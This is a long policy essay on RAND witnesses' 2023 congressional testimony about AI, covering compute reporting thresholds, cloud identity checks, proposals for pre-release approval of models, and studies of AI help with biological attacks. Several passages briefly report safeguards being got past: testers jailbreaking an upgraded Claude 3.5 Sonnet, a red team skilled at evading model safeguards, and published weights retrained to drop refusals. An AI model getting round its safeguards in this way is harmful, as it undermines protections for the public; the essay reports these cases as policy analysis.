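Section 4.2 of Biden's order also covered people who rent their computing power. It told Commerce to propose that cloud companies report foreigners who used their machines to train powerful models. This extended a plan that predated all of the RAND hearings. On January 19, 2021, President Trump had signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. That order was aimed at hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones.

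Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a draft covering both orders in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Under the draft, a cloud company would collect every new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses. It would use these to work out which customers were foreign, and then verify only those customers' identities.

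If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to verify any foreigner who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control. It would have to make foreign resellers carry out the same checks. Finally, it would have to tell Commerce when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included deliberately ignoring the signs.

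The draft was in one respect broader than what the RAND witnesses wanted. They were interested in very large computations, but it applied to every account, including free trials and services that only help websites load. However, Matheny had asked for checks on all customers who wanted to train large models, and the draft did not require checks on Americans. The reports on training runs also covered only foreigners, and under the order's interim definition, only runs that both exceeded 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

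The scheme focused on foreign customers largely because both orders relied on emergency powers over foreign threats, which are a poor basis for checking Americans. An American criminal could therefore pass the checks without difficulty, and a foreign government might pass them by setting up an American company and hiding who owned it. The bureau asked the public whether the data it proposed to collect would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

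Companies had objected as early as 2021, when the bureau received 21 comments on its first outline. Some said that capable hackers would evade an identity check. Others expected high costs, or thought that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. The bureau responded by letting each provider design its own programme, offering exemptions to providers with good security practices, and dropping the idea of checking national identity numbers.

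The objection about evasion is much weaker for a frontier training run than for a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A customer who wants that much has to negotiate a contract and book the machines well ahead, and can't open a new account under another name when the first one closes. A determined customer could split the work among several providers, but training across distant sites is slower and more awkward.

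Matheny also asked that AI developers check the people who use their finished models, but neither the order nor the draft included this request. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 were customers using a finished model. They didn't need to train one, so a report on large training runs would not have exposed them.

### The quarterly notice

The January 2024 draft covered foreigners who rent computers. For American developers, Commerce first used a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The government therefore learned something about large training runs at least once.

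In September 2024 Commerce proposed to make this reporting routine. Under the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email Commerce every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within the next six months. Commerce would reply with questions about the training, the weights, the security measures and the red-team tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the company did not go ahead with its plans, it would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report before it could stop emailing.

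In the draft, Commerce also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, even though chips often do both in a single step. Without such a rule, two companies could do identical runs and one could report twice as many operations as the other. Commerce excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation and which can double its advertised speed. It also removed the order's condition that all the machines in a cluster must be in the same data centre, but raised the minimum speed of the connection between them. The draft left the biological models for a separate survey.

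Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work. This is a trivial expense for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. A small developer could not have afforded a run that large, so the common complaint that reporting would crush small developers doesn't apply to this proposal.

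### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

A more serious complaint is that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, but the government wants to know what the model can do. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a model that writes excellent advertisements but would be useless to a terrorist. The order's separate threshold for models trained on biological data implies that a far smaller model might be more dangerous.

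This problem gets worse over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well under the threshold, with the same dangers. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing. And newer models often do better because they work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

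The best reply is that computing power is the only relevant measure known in advance. A developer has to decide how many chips to use before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Anyone who wants advance notice of a training run, or wants the weights protected from the first day, therefore has to use something like computing power. It is also fairly easy to check, because there are invoices for the chips and bills for the electricity they use.

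This reply works if a developer that crosses the threshold only has to fill in a form and answer some questions. The developer of a large but harmless model would then lose a few weeks to paperwork. Mistakes would be much more serious if the same number decided who needed a licence, and the case for a more direct measure would be stronger. Alstott used 10^26 as the threshold for compulsory security as well as for assessment. Such a rough measure is harder to justify for security requirements, though a model that cost over $100 million to make is worth guarding whether or not it is dangerous.

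The reply doesn't address small models that fall below the threshold. The usual solution is to let officials change the threshold. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo written while Biden's order was in force, also proposes a reporting threshold of 10^26, but with legal authority to revise it, for instance down to 10^25. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models but also more companies, and at some point officials would receive more reports than they could read. The memo puts the cost of handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year at $8 million and describes the bureau as under-resourced for this work.

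Collecting the reports creates a risk too. A list of every large cluster in the country, with notes on how its owner protects it, would be very useful to a spy. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of such data, but that doesn't protect it from hackers. The risk is a good reason to ask for less detail and guard it well, but a weaker reason not to ask at all, since a foreign intelligence service can probably find the largest data centres anyway.

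### The doubtful use of a 1950 law

The Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register that it could question AI companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Its argument starts with a clause that lets the president gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce said that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI and will need the most advanced models to keep up with foreign competitors. It concluded that the government must know who is developing these models and whether they are reliable and secure.

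The argument is reasonable so far, but it is more strained for the biological weapons tests. The obvious reason to want those results is public safety. Commerce connected them to the law by arguing that the government might need to invest in the defence industry to counter any dangers the tests revealed. The law's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which helps Commerce's case. But a judge could fairly have asked whether a permanent duty to report every quarter was still an industry study.

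In April 2023, Matheny had suggested using the Defense Production Act. It worked as a way to get information quickly, since companies were answering a compulsory survey nine months later. But it was fragile as a permanent basis for reporting, because courts might strike down this use of the law or the next administration might cancel the order, as the federation warned in its memo. The federation recommended that Congress pass a statute, which would have removed the legal doubt and survived a change of president.

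### What was left by late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duties. No court had ruled on the question by then, and Commerce had not turned either of its 2024 drafts into a final rule. Identity checks on foreign cloud customers still had a legal basis in Trump's 2021 order, but the instruction to report AI training runs was no longer in force.

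The federal replacement is voluntary and applies at a later stage. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to give the government 30 days of access to certain advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count. The order also rules out licensing or compulsory clearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and an earlier version would have given the government 90 days.

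Under this order, officials look at what a model can do, which answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure. But they can't use it to learn about unfinished training runs or companies that choose not to take part. The order also focuses on cyber abilities, so a model mainly useful for biology might not qualify. An official who relied on this order alone could first hear of a powerful model several months after it was stolen.

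State law still uses the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI laws, shows that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good results. Counting only the initial training would miss a good deal of the computing that developers now use. The law's fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

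SB 53 does less than the federal scheme to reveal training runs. Developers do not have to tell California that they have built a cluster or begun training. They publish a report when they release a model, and large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert the state to a model before its release, but only once the model is usable.

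On security, however, SB 53 goes further than Biden's order did. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. This is stronger than having to describe its security in a confidential report, because a developer that breaks its published framework violates the law and faces civil penalties. But the developer still chooses the measures, so the requirement is weaker than what Alstott wanted if "responsible" procedures meant a standard set by someone else.

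The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy an entire model, and the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. That would be too late for the danger that worried Matheny most. The California State Assembly records the harm requirement, which applies to certain kinds of incident, as one of the late changes to the bill.

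New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Two large states have kept this threshold, but neither has the federal government's access to intelligence about foreign thieves.

The threshold also covers more models than it once did. In September 2024 Commerce believed it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". That same month Elon Musk's company xAI announced it had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, which can perform about 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Under the assumptions above, a three-month training run on such a cluster would use about 3 × 10^26 operations. Outside estimates for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, are somewhat higher, between 4 and 5 × 10^26.

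Nvidia's next generation of chips is more than twice as fast as the H100, so a cluster with the same computing power needs about 40,000 of them. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models had passed 10^26 operations by late 2026. The threshold applied to almost no models in 2024, but it probably applies to most of the leading American models now.

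Legislators would have to raise the threshold of 10^26 operations as chips improve if its purpose is to single out the few most advanced developers. If its purpose is to mark the point at which a model may become dangerous, raising it would be a mistake, and efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. SB 53 leans towards the first purpose. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition so that it still describes models at the frontier, but only the legislature can change it. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that this may need another law.

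## Did RAND ask for the power to hold back unsafe models?

Two of RAND's three witnesses asked for more than reports on large training runs, which would be of limited use if officials couldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Matheny told senators in April 2023 that the country needed a licensing regime, and in September Alstott proposed letting the government hold a model back until its developer had dealt with its safety problems. Neither said what test a model would have to pass.

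### From "consider" to a red light

The first request was mild. In March Matheny asked national security organisations to "consider creating a regulatory framework" for AI, based on a study of its risks and benefits for security, civil liberties and competitiveness. A department could have complied without creating one.

Six weeks later he was much bolder. "I think we need a licensing regime," he told Senator Manchin, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, adding that large and capable models should need "certain guarantees of security before they are deployed". Releasing a model without a licence would be illegal, so the government could block it. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) contrasted this with the proposed six-month pause. Unlike the pause, which would have stopped every laboratory's largest projects, a licensing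 regime would stop only the models that failed to qualify.

In June Matheny asked for less. His written statement to the House Science Committee said the government should ensure that American AI projects carry out risk assessments before training, and safety evaluations and red-team tests before deployment. When he spoke, he limited this to "very large models" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He told Frank Lucas that the government could put the testing requirement, like the customer checks he proposed, into its contracts with cloud companies. He didn't say what should happen if a model did badly, so a developer would have had to run the tests but could still have released the model.

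Matheny may not have changed his mind between April and June. He told the Science Committee that his five proposals were within its jurisdiction, which covers research and technical standards more than licensing.

Alstott returned to the stronger request in September. He wanted an independent assessment of whether a frontier model, or its spread, would threaten national security, "similar to how rocket launches are reviewed by the Federal Aviation Administration". When Senator Hassan asked how to reduce the danger from people who get around a model's safeguards, he said the government could check certain models and then "give a green light or a red light".

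### What would happen at each stage

The first check in Alstott's plan comes before training, when there is no model to test. Assessors could look only at the planned size of the training run, the data it will use, how well the company guards its computers, and what its previous model could do.

The next checks come at regular intervals during the training run, when evaluators can test the copies of the weights that developers save. Alstott argued that this would save companies money, because faults are cheaper to fix early. If a company finds a serious problem a third of the way through a $100 million run, it can still avoid spending about $67 million. But a clean result at that point is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe, because the model may gain a dangerous ability later, including in the fine-tuning that follows the main run.

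The last check, before deployment, is the only one on a finished model. Hassan's question shows why it would have to be demanding. She retold a researcher's account that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to get dangerous instructions out of Meta's model. Meta published the weights of its models, so anyone could retrain them to ignore their safeguards. Assessors would have to test such a model with its safeguards removed, because testing it with them on would show little about what people could do with it a week after release.

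Alstott's wording leaves some doubt about what a red light would stop. He wrote that unsafe models could be "held for further development and release" until the problems were resolved. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee transcript, he said "held from further development and release". The spoken version makes better sense and is much stronger, because it would let the government halt a training run as well as a launch. Both versions use "could", so he was proposing a power rather than an automatic ban.

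He also left out a deadline for the assessors, a right of appeal, and any rule for models that a company uses internally but does not release. The last omission is less serious if assessors can intervene during training, but it would matter a good deal if the scheme began only at release.

### How far the rocket comparison goes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. One requirement is that the applicant show that expected public casualties are no more than one in 10,000 per launch. Engineers can estimate that number because they know how much fuel the rocket carries, where the pieces would fall if it blew up at any point in its flight, and how many people live underneath. The FAA also consults other departments about national security, which is close to what Alstott wanted for AI.

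Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI model. Suppose assessors fear that a model might help someone cause a disaster that kills a million people. To meet the FAA's limit, the chance of that disaster would have to be below 10^-4 ÷ 10^6, or one in ten billion. Tests can't show that a probability is anywhere near that low. If a model refuses a dangerous request in *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 30,000 trials without a failure would show, at that confidence level, a failure rate below about one in 10,000, and only for the kinds of request that the testers had thought of.

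Alstott used the comparison more modestly when Senator James Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI". He said that nobody in physics talks about responsible rocket launches, and that the FAA approves launches that point away from people's houses. He suggested that the government could likewise pick the largest threats to security and public safety and check for those. This is good advice on how to write a law because it replaces a vague virtue with a short list of harms, though it doesn't help anyone measure them.

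The FAA's handling of SpaceX's Starship shows what holding back a dangerous product can involve. The rocket broke apart on its first full test flight in April 2023. On September 8, eleven days before Alstott testified, the FAA closed its investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions, and Starship didn't fly again until November. The FAA wasn't responsible for the whole seven-month gap, because SpaceX needed much of that time to repair its launch pad. Even so, the length of the gap helps explain why AI companies might dislike the comparison.

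### Who would decide?

Senator Mitt Romney, the senior Republican at the September hearing, was more frightened of AI than hopeful about it. He had already heard other people suggest a trial period before release, but he doubted that Congress could write the rules. He said that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, that even this might be an overstatement, and that he didn't know what the stages of AI development were. He said a chief executive with this problem would put one person in charge and let that person hire experts, and he asked where in the government that person should work.

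Alstott replied that most uses of AI already had a regulator, but that no agency had clear authority over an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed". He suggested that Congress could give that authority to a new independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department, or the Department of Energy. Whichever agency Congress chose would need the authority to say that "we are not going to let that AI go out" and enough technical knowledge to understand the AI it was stopping.

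He did not choose among the four, although the choice matters. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has many scientists with security clearances. The Commerce bureau knows the chip industry, but Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who testified beside Alstott, said it had only 300 people and faced a budget cut after inflation. Romney thought Homeland Security already had too many responsibilities.

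Allen also described his time at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The center was allowed to employ 100 people, but the military sometimes sent staff who knew nothing about AI, and there was no course to train them. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown warned against giving a new office a lot of money at once. He wanted its budget to grow in stages, and he asked how it could avoid becoming too close to the industry it supervised.

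Alstott's plan would have required Congress to trust such an office with a lot of discretion. Lankford, in an exchange about government data, said the idea of "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. If senators can't write the technical rules for approving models before release and don't want officials to write them either, it's unclear who would.

### Better tests, prizes and a safe harbour

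Some of RAND's other requests would have made an approval scheme more workable. In June Matheny asked Congress to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, enough resources to continue its work on AI risk and participate fully in setting international standards. He had told Hassan in March that NIST should help create common test frameworks, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Without them, two agencies might test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions.

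Matheny also proposed ambitious research, which he called "moonshots", into general ways of evaluating AI systems before deployment, alongside work on chip controls and on agents that keep to a set of values. General methods would help because a test for one danger reveals little about others. A model that is bad at chemistry may be very good at breaking into computers, and a later model may have an ability for which no test exists. Nobody knew how to produce general methods in 2023, which is presumably why he called the research a moonshot.

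He recommended prize competitions to speed up the work. A prize pays only for results, and small businesses can compete without writing a long grant application. But somebody has to define success in advance. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a successful contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair faults in software. The organisers had planted most of the faults themselves, so they could count how many each team found. A prize for showing that a model is safe is much harder to offer, because the judges don't know what the competitors have missed.

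Alstott asked for a "safe harbor" in which companies and government could share safety problems and work on solutions. A company that finds a serious fault in its model has good reason to keep quiet, since customers may sue, regulators may investigate, and rivals may publicize the fault. A safe harbor would remove some of these risks for companies that report faults. Aviation has had something similar since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system, and the FAA will usually waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it promptly.

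Alstott didn't say which penalties his version would remove, and the choice is difficult. If the protection is too narrow, companies will say nothing, and if it is too broad, a careless company can escape liability by filing a report. The president could promise that federal agencies would not punish a company for what it disclosed, but only Congress could protect the company from private lawsuits. In June, Rumman Chowdhury had asked the Science Committee for a different protection, covering outside researchers who look for flaws and fear that the developer will sue them. The two protections would work well together, since outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to report.

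### What the government did instead

By December 2026 the federal government had adopted a good deal of testing and almost none of the power to act on it.

| Measure | Binding? | Who can refuse release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, for reporting test results, until January 2025 | The developer |
| AI Safety Institute agreements, from August 2024 | No | The developer |
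| Romney's framework and bill, April and December 2024 | No, never enacted | A federal office |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | No, not enacted | The federal government, if a developer avoids testing |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | The developer |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | The developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The developer |
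| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | No, a bill in committee | The federal government, within a deadline |

Biden's order did not let officials stop a release, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and launched the model the next day. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report only the relevant tests they had chosen to run, so a company that ran none would have had no results to report.

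In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. This differed from Alstott's plan because the testers could only give advice. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its British counterpart jointly reported that testers had got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases, using methods that were already public. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier. The same methods worked on other companies' models, so the result doesn't show that the release was reckless.

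The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention, but it makes it harder to call the centre's assessments independent, and independence was Alstott's first condition.

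Romney came closest to turning Alstott's plan into law. In April 2024, he and three other senators published a framework for overseeing hardware, development and deployment, the same three points where Alstott had wanted checks. Developers would have needed a licence to release a frontier model, and riskier models might have been licensed only for limited use. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency were among the options for running the scheme, and all three had been on Alstott's list in some form. In December, Romney introduced a bill, with Hassan among the sponsors, to create a review office in the Commerce Department. He retired two weeks later, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

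In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have had to take part before releasing an advanced model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Their bill didn't explicitly give the department the power to reject a model that performed badly. It would have required the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could have included that power.

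States have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on published safety frameworks. Illinois has added a law requiring outside audits. These can expose a company that ignores its own rules, but the developer still decides when to release a model.

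### The White House changes its mind, partly

In May 2026 the Trump administration seemed ready to go much further. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said a planned order would give companies a road map for releasing models to the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Nusca (2026) noted in *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* that the administration had previously criticised Biden's approach as burdensome. The centre had just announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate some of their models before release.

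The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to approve a drug, and selling it without approval is illegal. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed less than four weeks later, was voluntary and contained no such power or ban.

Even the voluntary tests are hard for outsiders to judge. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the testing framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to answer them, but they have much less reason to hide what counts as a bad result and what happens after one.

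A voluntary scheme can still give the White House some influence. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the companies agree, the British institute will have to wait for its American counterpart, which has one-eighth of its funding.

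The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 relies on the companies to supervise themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed to in December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. A board committee could refuse to release a model, and it would know far more about the model than a senator would. But its members have a duty to the company's shareholders, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

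In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill closer to Alstott's plan. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before release and again after major changes. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Unlike Alstott's plan, the bill has no checks during training.

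### The case against approval before release

The best objection is that Alstott proposed making release depend on tests of powerful AI for dangerous abilities, but wrote in the same statement that the science of such testing was "still in its infancy". Testing has improved since, but Rob van der Veer of the Software Improvement Group, a technology consultancy, told Fortune in 2026 that models "will remain fragile, no matter how much we test them". Government approval might also make the public trust a model more than the tests justify.

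Defenders can reply that a test may reveal danger even if it can't prove safety. If a model reliably breaks into well-defended computers, officials don't need a complete theory of AI to know it is dangerous. This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower power than the rocket comparison does. The FAA makes the applicant show that a launch is safe enough. For AI, a more realistic rule would let the developer release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Alstott's phrase, "determined to be insufficiently safe", fits either rule, but Hassett's comparison with drugs fits only the stricter one, which few models could honestly satisfy.

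Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, worried in June 2023 that Congress didn't know enough to create a licensing regime and would make mistakes. She leaned towards registration, which would let the government see who was building models and allow outsiders to audit them without anyone having to ask permission. Registration is much easier to run than licensing, and an error in a register does less damage than wrongly refusing a license. But registration alone provides no way to stop a dangerous model once someone discovers it.

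The worry that oversight favours large companies applies to licensing too. Chowdhury told Lofgren that heavy requirements would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that a licence should depend on how many people a product affects. Under Alstott's threshold, students and almost every small company would not have had to apply for a licence. But the thousands of small firms that build products on other people's published models would still lose access to any model that the government held back.

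Companies worry more about delay than about paperwork. The FAA normally has up to 180 days to decide on a launch licence, and an AI company may release its next model within that time. The Gottheimer bill limits the wait to 60 days and lets the developer proceed if officials are late. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through by failing to finish its review. Alstott proposed checks during training, which would shorten the final review because the assessors would already know the model.

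If the United States held back a model, a foreign developer could still publish a similar one. Romney raised this problem at the September hearing. When Allen suggested technical marks that would help expose faked videos, Romney asked what would prevent the Chinese or the Russians from making fakes without the marks. Allen answered that the rule would still hinder amateurs. That answer works less well for AI models, since an amateur can download a foreign one. It is fairly convincing while American models are ahead, because holding back the most capable model then gives some time to prepare defences.

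How much power the government needs depends partly on how a company releases its model. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government can order a recall if a fault appears later. A company that offers a model through its own website can similarly withdraw it or block a dangerous use, but it can't recall published weights once other people have copied them. The case for a government veto is therefore much stronger for published weights than for models that stay on the company's computers, provided the company can prevent their theft.

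## Was the warning about AI and biological weapons borne out?

When Alstott asked for the power to hold back unsafe models, he described the danger of a man-made pandemic in the most detail. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have since tested his warning in experiments, and two administrations have followed part of his advice on synthetic DNA.

### What the witnesses claimed

Matheny's first warning was about synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material, and it hardly involved AI. In the February 2023 presentation that RAND published, he said that new biological tools "could enable a state, group, or individual to construct novel viruses" able to kill many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. The AI dangers he named that day were cyber weapons and disinformation. He wanted the intelligence agencies to watch foreign work in both fields and share what they learned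 with allies.

He brought the two subjects together in March, with AlphaFold as an example, and called for more biodefence. Vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and protective equipment help against a dangerous virus wherever it came from, so his advice didn't depend on how much AI would help an attacker.

Alstott made a much stronger claim in September, writing that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". The help he described ranged from conceiving an attack to carrying it out. He expected that, without safeguards, better models would keep lowering the barriers until "a lone actor can cause a pandemic, killing millions". He added that machines for making DNA were becoming cheaper, more reliable and more common. In 2025, Mitre returned to the idea that AI could help nonexperts make weapons.

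Three claims about AI and biological weapons are easy to confuse. The first is that a model may give people information relevant to an attack, which researchers can check by asking it questions. The second is that this information may make a beginner more likely to succeed, which researchers can check only by comparing beginners who have a model with beginners who don't. The third is that one person may be able to cause a pandemic, which nobody can test directly. Alstott's word "assisting" covers anything from a useful reading list to the decisive step in an attack. Few people would call the weakest kind of assistance a threat to national security, since a university library provides it too.

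### RAND tests the models of 2023

RAND researchers published preliminary results in October 2023, a month after Alstott's hearing. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) reported that language models could produce worrying text but left open whether it would make any practical difference. They answered that question in January 2024, in a final report on models from the summer of 2023.

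For that report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into teams of three to play the attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. There were four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. Three teams worked on each scenario, making 12 in all. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team.

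Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to argue about their scores and then scored again. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, so that strong logistics couldn't make up for very weak biology. One team got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. A simple average would have been 2.88.

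The teams with a model did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 compared with 3.52 for the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time if the models made no difference. No plan was good enough to give a real attacker a sound basis for acting.

With only twelve teams, the study couldn't measure the effect of having a model precisely. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. But an extra 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan only to 4.3, which on the experts' scale still means a plan with multiple flaws.

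Differences between people mattered more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help. The third was expert at getting around models' safeguards and had no background in biology, yet it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging from the chat logs, it seems to have owed its result to careful reading of published research. The experts also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11.

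Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that because the teams had only written plans, RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. This criticism is fair, although the laboratory work the study left out would probably have been harder than the planning. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The result therefore partly reflects that model's safeguards, and is weaker evidence about a published model that someone has retrained to answer everything.

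These findings are hard to reconcile with Alstott's statement. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, the same models he had said could help with every stage. The worrying outputs they found generally matched what was already on the internet. His statement holds only if "assisting" means supplying information that people could have found anyway.

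### Models that outscore virologists

The claim that models supply relevant information is much stronger today. Pannu (2025), a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that language models now have broader knowledge of biology than any individual. Some outscore expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about practical technique and interpreting images. On another test, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots. Pannu added that the latest models answer many ordinary biology questions but refuse those about weapons.

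In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey took a more alarming view than Mouton and his colleagues, arguing that developers' safety assessments underestimated the danger. Such assessments often assume that beginners will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey thought this obstacle was exaggerated, and reported that three leading models could accurately describe how to recover a known virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the models' instructions but did not ask beginners to follow them.

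### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment needed to test this argument and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received training only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models.

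The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The judges did not know which group had submitted each sample.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five without (6.6 percent). A higher share of people with models succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate than people without.

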